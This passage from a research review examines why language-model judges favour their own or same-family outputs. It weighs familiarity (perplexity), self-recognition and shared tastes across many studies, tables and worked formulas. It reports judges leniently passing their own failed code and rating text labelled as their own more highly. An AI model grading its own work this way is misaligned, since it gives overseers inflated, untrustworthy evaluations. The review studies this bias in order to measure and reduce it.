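In the example, this is −0.122 + 0.659 = 0.537. Averaged over both models in a pair, a model's own text must be at least as familiar to it as the other model's text, but the other's text may be more familiar to one of the two.

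These results assume that the writer samples from its full distribution and that the reader has the same context. In practice, developers often make models favour likely tokens. If p always wrote its more likely token, its average surprise at its own text would be −ln 0.6 = 0.511, which is lower than its average surprise at q's text. Missing context can instead raise a model's surprise at its own answer, because the model later reads the answer without the instructions or reasoning that led to it.

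### How familiar a model's own text is in practice

Measurements generally show that a model's own text is more familiar to it. Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six of their eight judges, and all six had lower average perplexity on their own responses than on other models'. When Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by their perplexity to each open judge, the judge's own outputs rarely fell in the less predictable half. In *Who Judges Matters*, text from a judge's own model family was also more predictable to it, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4).

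Training after pretraining accounts for part of this. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through two further stages of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example answers, and the second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Each version wrote about 200 very short stories. The researchers used the other family's base model, which shared no training with the writer, to measure how surprising the stories were.

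The trained versions' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% less for Zephyr. Like q in the example, trained models therefore write text that is also easier for outsiders to predict.

Part of the familiarity was specific to the model family. For each story, Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted the average surprise of the family's base model from that of its final model, so a negative number means training made the story more familiar.

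| Who wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.434 | +0.243 |
| After SFT | −0.121 | −0.139 |
| After DPO | −0.567 | −0.325 |

Models from the other family showed some of the same pattern, which suggests that both families share a chatbot style. Subtracting this shared part left most of the change for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr. The top and bottom rows exaggerate the change because the base and final models wrote the text in them and also do the scoring, and a model predicts its own samples well. (Zephyr's DPO model is its final model.) The best evidence is the drop from −0.121 to −0.567 for OLMo-2, because neither scoring model wrote those stories.

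### Less uncertainty on their own text

G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which differs from surprise. In the two-token example, p's entropy is 0.673 before the token appears, regardless of who writes it. A reader's entropy can differ between two texts only because the earlier tokens change its predictions for the later ones. When a model samples its own text, its average surprise equals its average entropy, but on other text the two can differ, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

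The five chat models in the experiment had between 27 and 72 billion parameters. They answered 20 simple questions, such as how vaccines work, and then processed their own and one another's answers. Each model was least uncertain when processing its own answers. Because this held for all five, it can't be explained by one model writing text that makes every reader confident. The gap was widest when the text appeared as the Assistant's own turn, and smaller when it appeared in the user's message, where a judge would normally see it.

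The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such gap on the same texts. G. and Lindsey traced the effect through the training of OLMo-3 32B:

| Training stage | Was uncertainty lower on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | No |
| After SFT | Only in the Assistant's turn |
| After DPO | Yes, in every format |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Yes, by a wider margin |

SFT and DPO both train on off-policy text, so a model can develop this response without training on its own current output. The gap also grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion.

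To find the cause, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one token of varying likelihood, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprise and ΔH is the resulting change in entropy, then roughly

ΔH / H = a × (S − H) / H + c.

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the model's uncertainty about what follows, and a less surprising one lowers it. The strength of this effect, a, was about the same in the base and chat models. But with chat formatting, uncertainty fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected (c was strongly negative).

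Changing the model's activations along the directions that track surprise also changed its entropy, which shows that this internal signal causally affects entropy. Changing them along the directions that track entropy did almost nothing. G. and Lindsey conclude that surprise causes part of the effect, and they leave the rest unexplained.

The model seems to use something else when asked about authorship. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 70B answered an open request, such as "Think of a food", and was then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Researchers replaced the stored activations for the request with those from a more specific request, such as one to describe haggis. An answer about some other food now clashed with the stored request, and the model reported that someone else had written the opening. The swap had this effect for all eight topics tested, though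 for some only at certain points in the answer.

The replacement could also hide a real insertion, even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the model's report, and the rest reproduced the full effect. This may explain why perplexity predicted Llama 3 8B's claims of authorship so poorly in Ackerman and Panickssery's work. But the researchers asked about an answer in the same conversation, not a quoted text, and none of these experiments measured grades.

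### The first links between probability and scores

Two studies from early 2024 compared a text's probability with the scores judges gave it. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) used texts that human raters had already scored. For each text, they subtracted the human score from the judge's score and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the judge overrates probable text.

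For sentences generated from structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. For corrected grammar, it was 0.43 and 0.21. On the structured-data task, the bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5) than for fluency (0.26). That makes sense if probability is a reasonable guide to fluency but a poor guide to whether a sentence contains the right facts. Giving the judge eight examples of texts it was likely to misjudge, with human scores, cut the correlation on this task to 0.02 for Llama 2 and 0.32 for GPT-3.5.

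Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, grouped summaries of news articles by the score they had received and calculated the average perplexity of each group. The figures for coherence were:

| Coherence score | Average perplexity, scored by GPT-4 | Average perplexity, scored by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
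| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

GPT-4's scores tracked perplexity much more closely than the experts' did. GPT-4's scores also tracked the perplexity of the *article*, but the experts' did not. Unusual articles may be harder for GPT-4 to follow, or their summaries may be worse in ways the experts missed.

Neither study shows that GPT models favour text that is familiar to them, because neither could obtain those models' own probabilities for the text. Stureborg and colleagues calculated perplexity with an older OpenAI model. Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2 13B's probabilities for both judges, and still found the stronger correlation for GPT-3.5. They therefore measured GPT-3.5's preference for text that is predictable to another model. They also used the log-probability of the whole text, which falls with every added token, so some of the correlation may reflect a preference for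 shorter texts.

### The perplexity experiment

Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea with each judge's own probabilities, again using responses and votes from Chatbot Arena.

1. For each judge, they calculated the perplexity of both responses, given the user's request, and took the difference.
2. They sorted the pairs into groups by the size of that difference.
3. In each group, they compared how often the judge chose a given response with how often humans chose it.
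4. They repeated the analysis separately for pairs that included the judge's own response and pairs that did not.

Four of the six judges (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Koala 13B and oasst-pythia 12B) favoured lower-perplexity responses more strongly than humans did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four also rated their own responses much as they rated other responses. The other two judges, Dolly-v2 and StableLM, were exceptions. Wataoka and colleagues took the overall pattern as support for their perplexity explanation.

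The main gap in the evidence is that Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test the role of perplexity in the judgements of GPT-4, which had by far the largest self-preference in their study, because its perplexities weren't available. They couldn't test GPT-3.5 for the same reason. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also followed perplexity more than humans did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' responses, so the models could judge only text by others, which ruled out a comparison with their own.

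Among the models tested, a preference for low perplexity didn't always come with measured self-preference. Oasst-pythia favoured predictable text more than humans did, and its own text was more predictable to it, yet its equal-opportunity gap was negative. That gap also reflects how often a model's answers win, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity, but it shows that self-preference is hard to infer from the perplexity curve.

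Human voters also make mistakes, which can make a judge seem biased toward predictable text. Suppose that in one group the more predictable response is better in 80% of pairs. A perfect judge picks it 80% of the time, but voters who are right 80% of the time pick it in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. The judge then appears biased by 12 percentage points, even though the gap comes entirely from the voters' mistakes. This matters more for the newer Llama models than for Vicuna 7B, which was probably less accurate than the voters.

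### Familiarity as a shortcut

The simplest explanation is that a judge treats ease of prediction as a sign of quality. People seem to do something similar. Psychologists have found that text that is easy to process seems more truthful and better written, an effect known as processing fluency. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for it in the human ratings that developers use for training. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness and tested whether people found the more typical one more helpful, with typicality measured by a base model's log-probability per token. They modelled the rating as

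rating = true quality + α × log-probability + noise.

A positive α means that raters reward typical text. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. But equally correct answers can differ in quality. Typical wording may be clearer, and people would then be right to find it more helpful.

The shortcut may often work for a language model. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the log-probability of models' answers with their correctness on six benchmarks. In chat models and other post-trained models, likelier answers were mostly more accurate, and the relationship was strongest on MATH500. IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, was the only benchmark where likelier answers were less accurate. These correlations were calculated from the averages of ten groups of answers, so the relationship is looser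 for individual answers.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give an example that suggests why IFEval is different. A prompt asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short, generic email with only a few placeholders is more probable than one that follows the instruction. A judge that relied on familiarity would therefore do badly on prompts like this one, although it would do well on maths.

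G. and Lindsey's surprise signal is an obvious candidate for the cue behind such a shortcut. They showed that it affects the model's certainty about the next token, but a model can be certain about the next token without rating the text as good.

### Training that ties probability to reward

Training on preferences creates a mathematical link between probability and reward. In the usual set-up, developers look for a model π that earns a high average reward r without moving too far from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, where β sets the penalty for moving away. For a request x and response y, the best possible model is

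π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took logarithms and rearranged this to give

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO uses this to train a model directly on preferences, with no separate model to supply rewards. It is tempting to conclude that a trained model assigns high reward to whatever it finds probable, but the reward depends on how much training *changed* the probability. Here is a made-up example with β = 1:

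| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Implied reward, without the shared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.30 |

Response A is 20 times as probable as B, but B has the higher implied reward. Under the preference model that DPO assumes, B would win with a probability of 10 / (10 + 2), or 83%. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) instead defines a model's reward for a response as the response's average log-probability under that model, with no reference model. If the two responses were equally long, A would then get the higher reward. This definition assumes a link between familiarity and approval, so it can't be evidence for that link.

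Neither formula describes what a model does when asked for a verdict. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the reward implied by the probability ratio with an explicit reward, which an added output layer calculates from the model's internal representation of the text. The implied reward depended more on the exact words than the explicit reward did, and was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. They also trained models to answer whether a response was good, using the probability of "Yes" as the score, which is much closer to how an LLM judge works. Their main conclusions about explicit rewards held for these models too.

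They also showed that a model can learn to verify an answer without becoming able to write it. In their test, a correct route through a graph visits every point once and returns to the start. After training on graphs, a small model's implied rewards distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, but the model never produced a correct route itself.

Training could still teach judges to like predictable text, through the data rather than the formula. If human raters favour typical responses with weight α, then according to Zhang and colleagues the best model under the objective above is proportional to

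π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β).

If α and β are equal, training changes the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good responses from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. This makes the model's writing more predictable, and a judge that learned from the same ratings might acquire the raters' taste.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by using every version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr as a judge as well as a writer. Each version judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. Nik Khah and Bahreini then estimated how its choice changed with the difference in average surprise between the two stories, adjusting for length. The table shows the change in the probability of choosing a story as "better" for each extra unit of surprise. A negative number means the judge favoured the more predictable story.

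| Judge | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| After SFT | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| After DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final model, if different | −0.069 | |

These effects are small because the average pair differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 units. The largest shift towards predictable stories after training was less than one percentage point, though the data can't rule out a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 on pairs with especially large differences. When asked which text was "more creative", one trained judge, Zephyr's SFT version, strongly favoured less predictable text, choosing a scrambled copy over the original story 87% of the time.

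This is the most direct evidence against the idea that post-training makes models prefer predictable writing, but it covers only two families of 7-billion-parameter models and ten story prompts. Each pair also contained stories from different training stages, and the trained stages produced more predictable stories, so the results can't separate a judge's preference for predictability from a preference for a particular stage's writing. No judge read its own family's stories, so the results provide little evidence about self-preference.

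### Shared beliefs and tastes

Familiarity may not influence the judge at all. If a model's standards for a good answer include an opening caveat, it will write caveats and give high marks to answers that have them. Its own answers will then be both familiar to it and highly rated, with neither causing the other. Wataoka and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for GPT-4, which may favour responses that follow its own policies, as with the caveat before its list of blue items.

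Rodriguez and colleagues formalize this idea for questions with right and wrong answers. A model has uncertain beliefs about which answers are valid. When it writes, it picks an answer it considers valid, and when it checks an answer, its approval is the probability that the answer is valid. Writing and checking depend on the same beliefs, but writing also depends on how common an answer is.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that helium is a noble gas, and equally sure about oganesson, a rare artificial element. When asked for an example of a noble gas, it names helium 40% of the time if it considers helium valid, but names oganesson only 0.1% of the time if it considers oganesson valid. Suppose also that the same rates apply when it is asked for a *wrong* example and considers the element invalid.

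| | Helium | Oganesson |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming it as a right answer | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 |
| Probability of naming it as a wrong answer | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 |
| Ratio | 9 | 9 |
| Probability of approving it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Helium is 400 times as probable as oganesson, yet the model approves both equally. The ratio removes the effect of how common each answer is and recovers the odds of approval, 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In general,

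log odds of approval = log p(naming it as right) − log p(naming it as wrong) + log r,

where r compares how readily the model names the answer in the two situations. In the example r is 1, so its logarithm is zero.

Real models aren't this consistent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that raw log-probability was only weakly related to a model's own verdict. The correlation was 0.16 on IFEval, 0.34 on programming problems and 0.32 on questions about categories, such as examples of a fruit. Subtracting the log-probability of the same text as a deliberately wrong answer raised the correlations to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.48. Subtracting the text's log-probability without any question instead gave higher correlations on IFEval (0.44) and categories (0.50), but a lower one on programming (0.22).

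These results suggest that familiarity is a poor stand-in for what a model believes, and that removing the effect of common wording usually brings familiarity and belief closer. We'd expect these results if writing and judging share a common cause. But they don't rule out that judges use familiarity as a shortcut, since a cue that explains only a small part of a model's verdicts could still decide close comparisons. The models also judged whether individual texts from several sources were correct, so the correlations may differ when a judge compares its own writing with a rival's.

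### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations can produce a correlation between familiarity and approval, and more than one may be true. They do make different predictions about what happens when we change one thing at a time:

| Change | Familiarity as a shortcut | Training ties probability to reward | Shared beliefs and tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a text less predictable without changing its content or quality | Lower grade | Lower grade only if the new wording gained less probability in training | Little change |
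| Alter the judge's internal surprise signal but not the text | Grade changes | No clear prediction | Little change |
| Compare a judge before and after preference training | No clear prediction | Grades follow the rewarded qualities more closely after training | Grades and writing change together |
| Teach the model a false fact | Grade changes if the wording becomes more predictable | Depends on which answers training rewarded | The model writes the fact and approves it, even in unfamiliar wording |

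None of the three explanations easily accounts for Chae and colleagues' finding that a label can change the score of an unchanged text, so the effect of beliefs about authorship probably needs a separate explanation.

It is hard to change a text's predictability without changing anything else. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of getting less predictable stories from Zephyr's final model. Asking for an improbable story had no clear effect on surprise. Making the model sample more randomly raised the average surprise by 0.77 per token, but some stories stopped making sense. In one, a map both showed and omitted a river that hadn't existed for centuries. Choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories gave a smaller difference of 0.18, and two of the four less predictable stories that they checked had serious breaks in logic.

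They read eight pairs from the last two methods without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge with the same preference might therefore be choosing the better story. They did not run the judges on these pairs, and suggest that a proper test would need a stronger writer, or human-written stories that people had rated for quality.

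## What happens when recognition, familiarity and authorship are varied separately?

A model's own answer is usually familiar to it, may be recognisable as its own, and tends to make claims the model would judge correct. Any of these could make a judge favour the answer. Researchers have tried, with partial success, to separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. Telling a judge that it wrote a text usually raises the grade, and changing a few words of the judge's own answer weakens its preference for that answer. But none of these studies changes familiarity alone, and some of the preference seems to arise because the judge agrees with what its own answer says.

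### What each account predicts

In an ideal experiment, only one property of the text would change at a time. The three accounts would then make different predictions:

| What changes | Recognition | Familiarity | Shared beliefs and tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated author, with the text unchanged | Grade changes | No change | No change |
| Predictability, with the content and apparent author unchanged | No change | Grade changes | No change |
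| Signs of who wrote it, with predictability and content unchanged | Grade changes | No change | No change |
| The opinion expressed, with style and predictability unchanged | No change | No change | Grade changes |

Recognition here means any belief about who wrote the text, whether the judge works it out or reads it in a label. Researchers can also change the apparent author by moving an error from one conversation turn to another.

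Only the first change is easy to make. The words that make a text predictable to the model that wrote it are often the same words that identify its author, so rewording the text changes both how predictable and how recognizable it is. Opinions are just as hard to isolate, because a model arguing for an answer it rejects will probably write something less predictable and perhaps less convincing.

### Adjusting for familiarity

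Awuni and colleagues approached the problem statistically in *Who Judges Matters*. They used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared the responses from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge rated its own text, so the study measures same-family preference.

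Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate fixed and tested whether a family's responses get more support from its own judge than from the other judges. Support is the share of comparisons won, averaged over the two presentation orders. A more obvious measure is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the other three, but this mostly reflects which family writes the best responses, and it correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength.

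| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift (points) | Own judge's support for it minus support for rivals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

(The lifts come from unrounded figures. The Gemma and Llama entries in the last column follow from the fact that each judge's support for the four families adds up to 200%.)

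The Yi judge favored Yi's responses, supporting them more often than the other three judges did. It looks unbiased in the last column because it supported them about as often as it supported other families' responses. Much of the Qwen judge's extreme apparent bias in that column reflects the strength of Qwen's responses, which the other judges also preferred. If b is a family's general strength and γ is the extra support from its own judge, the measure in the last column equals 4/3 × (b + γ), while the lift is 4/3 × γ.

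The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It was about the same (6.6 points) when the smaller models of each family did the judging at higher numerical precision. Adjusting for human preferences did not reduce the lift on the 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed and all four judges gave a verdict. Because no judge saw its own text, correct self-recognition can't explain the lift, though a judge might mistake a related model's text for its own.

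Responses from the judge's own family were also more predictable to it. Awuni and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how much of the preference remains among responses that are about equally predictable. After adjusting for quality, style and length, a shared family raised the log-odds of the judge's support by 0.299, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. When they also adjusted for how much more probable the response was than its rival under the judge model, the increase fell to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. This 61% reduction is the study's headline result, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

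Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. That causal path would be mediation, in which the shared family makes the text familiar and the familiarity leads the judge to prefer it. But a regression can show the same pattern without mediation. Suppose judges favour their family's responses only because the family shares a taste, such as a liking for numbered lists, and text matching this taste is also more probable to them. If the taste accounts for 61% of the variation in probability among responses from the same source, and the rest is noise, a simple linear regression will show exactly a 61% reduction, even though probability has no effect on the verdict.

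The 61% reduction could also occur if familiarity caused all of the preference. Awuni and colleagues measured probability over only the first 400 characters of each response. If only 61% of the variation in this rough measure reflects how familiar the full response is, the reduction would still be 61%, and the remaining effect would be an artefact of poor measurement. The result is therefore compatible with familiarity explaining all of the preference or none of it.

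A smaller technical problem is that adding a predictor to a regression on log-odds can change the other predictors' coefficients, even if it is unrelated to those predictors. This usually makes the coefficients larger, so it probably didn't cause the fall.

### A taste for model-written text in general

Comparing judges on the same text doesn't always reveal self-preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. Each of the five also wrote descriptions, so Żatuchin could calculate how much more often a model's text won when that model was choosing, after adjusting for the text's overall appeal and each chooser's liking for model-written text.

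This own-model premium was 1.9 percentage points over 21,828 choices, with a 95% interval of −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested it by relabelling the choosers in all 120 possible ways, and 14% of the relabellings gave a premium at least as large. The experiment would have detected a true premium of five points 97% of the time, so a large premium is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a premium of two or three points.

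The general preference was much larger. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. A shared preference for chatbot-like writing could explain this without any model recognising its own text. But in most tests of self-preference, a model chooses between its own text and another model's, and these models never faced that choice. A slight preference for its own style might matter more in those tests, because both texts already have the chatbot style.

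### Splitting a judge's own outputs

Another approach is to sort outputs by familiarity or recognition and measure self-preference within each group. Pombal and colleagues did this for nine open judges, using the ratio described earlier, where 1 means a judge passes its own failed outputs as often as those of unrelated models.

| Group of outputs | IFEval | Medical criteria | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
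| Most familiar quarter | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) |
| Recognised as its own | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) |
| Not recognised as its own | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |

The first row compares a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that also had low perplexity for it. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1. It was close to 1 on IFEval and the medical criteria, where there was little self-preference to explain, but it stayed at 1.48 on code. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity can't fully account for self-preference.

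A quarter of the outputs is too broad a group to show this. Twelve models wrote the outputs, so even if all of a judge's own outputs fell in its most familiar quarter, they would make up only a third of it, and they could easily be the most predictable third. The other models' outputs in that quarter are the ones the judge found easiest to predict, so their errors may be easier or harder to spot than usual. Judges' own outputs rarely fall in the less familiar quarters, so the estimates there are too imprecise to help. In the third quarter, the ratio for code was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

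The recognition split looks much clearer. Judges were lenient towards their own failed code when they recognised it, and stricter than usual when they didn't. As noted earlier, though, a judge that mistakes a failed program for a working one may therefore both pass it and identify it as its own. Other models' outputs also weren't split this way. If judges were equally lenient towards failed code that they wrongly identified as their own, that would at least show that the identification matters more than the true author.

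Combining nine judges could also produce a split much like the real one even if no judge's leniency depended on recognition. For example, one judge might claim every program as its own and have a ratio of 1.9, while another claims none and has a ratio of 0.7. Such splits are weak evidence about causes, as sorting by length shows. On code, the ratio for all twelve judges was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, probably because long programs are harder to check.

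### Removing the model's own wording

In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, the judges rate lists of ready-made sentences, so none of the wording is a model's own. Each of the ten models made 30 selections, and every judge rated all 300 three times for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

Before any adjustment, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher on the seven-point scale, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. Much of this reflected the quality of the selections, as nearly every judge rated Kimi's highly.

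The lack of an overall preference reported earlier depends on which judges are included. With all ten, Chae and colleagues found an adjusted average preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time for every quality. A judge like this can look biased without favouring anything. If it gives everything a 6 and the other judges give its selections low scores, its 6s for those selections will seem generous.

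To check the exclusion, they also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let each have a different self-preference. The average was again 0.18, but the interval was now −0.08 to 0.44. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points, more than twice the average. The blind preference therefore disappeared only on average, and some judges may favour their own selections by nearly half a point while others mark theirs down.

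Chae and colleagues argue that this counts against familiarity as the explanation. The models made selections in distinct ways, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it.

But that isn't familiarity in the sense that perplexity measures, because none of the judges had written the sentences for the task. A model may prefer a sentence enough to pick it from a list of 200 without finding its wording much easier to predict when it appears among 20 others in random order. Suppose a judge found each of its chosen sentences ten times as probable as the sentences another model chose, and each sentence had 20 tokens. The difference would be ln(10) / 20, or about 0.12 per token, a sixth of the gap Awuni and colleagues found between same-family and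 other responses. Chae and colleagues did not report perplexities, so the real difference could be larger or close to zero.

The null result may be harder for the shared-taste account to explain. If a model's tastes shape both what it selects and what it approves, it should rate its own selections highly even when it wrote none of the text, but on average these judges didn't. One possible reason is that the two tasks used different standards, since the models chose sentences that would be useful for a story and then rated the set for qualities such as originality.

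### Changing only the stated author

In the second part of the experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with others that it had rated almost equally without labels. All ten judges showed the effect described earlier, a higher average score for selections labelled as the judge's own.

For six judges, the labels moved scores in opposite directions from the unlabelled ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, raised selections labelled as its own by 0.30 points and lowered those labelled as another model's by 0.34. The other four were less symmetrical:

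| Judge | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

This is the cleanest test of the three accounts because the text stays the same. But the two labels differ in more than authorship, since "another language model" also makes explicit that a machine made the selection. Adding a third label, such as "a person's selection", would separate the penalty for machine authorship from the penalty for not being the judge's own.

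The effect also appeared with research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 compared with the "other" label, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Since the label didn't raise every score, it may change what the judge expects of a proposal, so that proposals labelled as its own seem more exciting and less practical.

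Real names have less consistent effects. In 2024 tests on two news datasets, swapping them sharply changed GPT-4's preference on only one. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, showing them slightly reduced self-preference.

### Replacing two words

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, by Mahbub and Feng, tested recognition in unlabelled text by altering the text itself. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each choice. The same models then judged pairs of answers, with access to the passage. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers switched order.

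The larger models overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 judged that its answers beat other models' answers 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%. In cases where the judge's own answer was the wrong one, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. Judges then chose the right answer more often and recognised their own text less often. Mahbub and Feng repeated this with four more judges:

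| Judge | Chose the right answer: before | After | Recognised its own text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms' effect seems to depend on something about the judge's own wording, not just on the reasons getting worse. Human annotators saw no difference in quality in a check of 500 examples, and the altered reasons changed verdicts much less when another model was the judge.

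Mahbub and Feng attribute the change to weaker recognition, but the table gives this only limited support. Mistral Small almost never recognised its own text, yet it improved the most and had the strongest tendency to choose its own wrong answer. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5-Air improved by the same amount, although recognition fell three times as much for GLM.

Familiarity could explain the results just as well. Replacing a word that the model chose with a synonym makes the text less predictable, especially to that model. In a 40-token reason, raising the surprise of two tokens from 0.5 to 6.5 increases the average by 0.3 per token, nearly half the gap between families in *Who Judges Matters*. The original words may already have been unpredictable to another judge, in which case the synonyms would make less difference. Mahbub and Feng chose this method partly because programs that detect machine-written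 text rely on the same effect, but they did not measure perplexity.

A similar pattern appeared with code. A separate model rewrote programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different style, keeping only versions that gave the same output on every test. When Llama 3.3 judged its own failing programs against working ones from GPT-3.5, restyling its programs raised its accuracy from 23% to 55%. Its recognition of its own code hardly changed, going from 13.6% to 14.3%. The percentages imply that there were only about 22 programs, but the improvement didn't depend on a fall in measured recognition.

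It is also unclear how much self-preference there was to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 28.8% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models'. For those two judges, the synonyms may have reduced a general tendency to choose wrong answers.

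Synonyms also make a judge less inclined to choose its own answer when that answer is right, which is a drawback if the method is used as a remedy. Across all answers, right and wrong, DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 points less accurate, while Llama 3.1 8B became 5.4 points more accurate.

### Making both answers sound alike

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. They expected this to reduce the preference, but judges chose their own wrong answers more often than before and also became better at picking out their own answers. If wording were the main cause of the preference, giving both answers the same style should have removed it.

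Their explanation is that the judge still agrees with its own answer. It may repeat the misreading that led to that answer, a possibility raised earlier for GPT-5's code. When the answers don't differ in style, the judge can use this agreement to decide which one is better and even which one it wrote. In this case, recognition results from the agreement and doesn't cause the preference.

This also counts against familiarity as the main cause, since rewriting the rival's answer in the judge's own words should have made it more predictable and helped it. But the judge may paraphrase an argument badly when it disagrees with the conclusion. The study of human ratings covered the synonyms but not the paraphrases, so lower quality could still explain the result.

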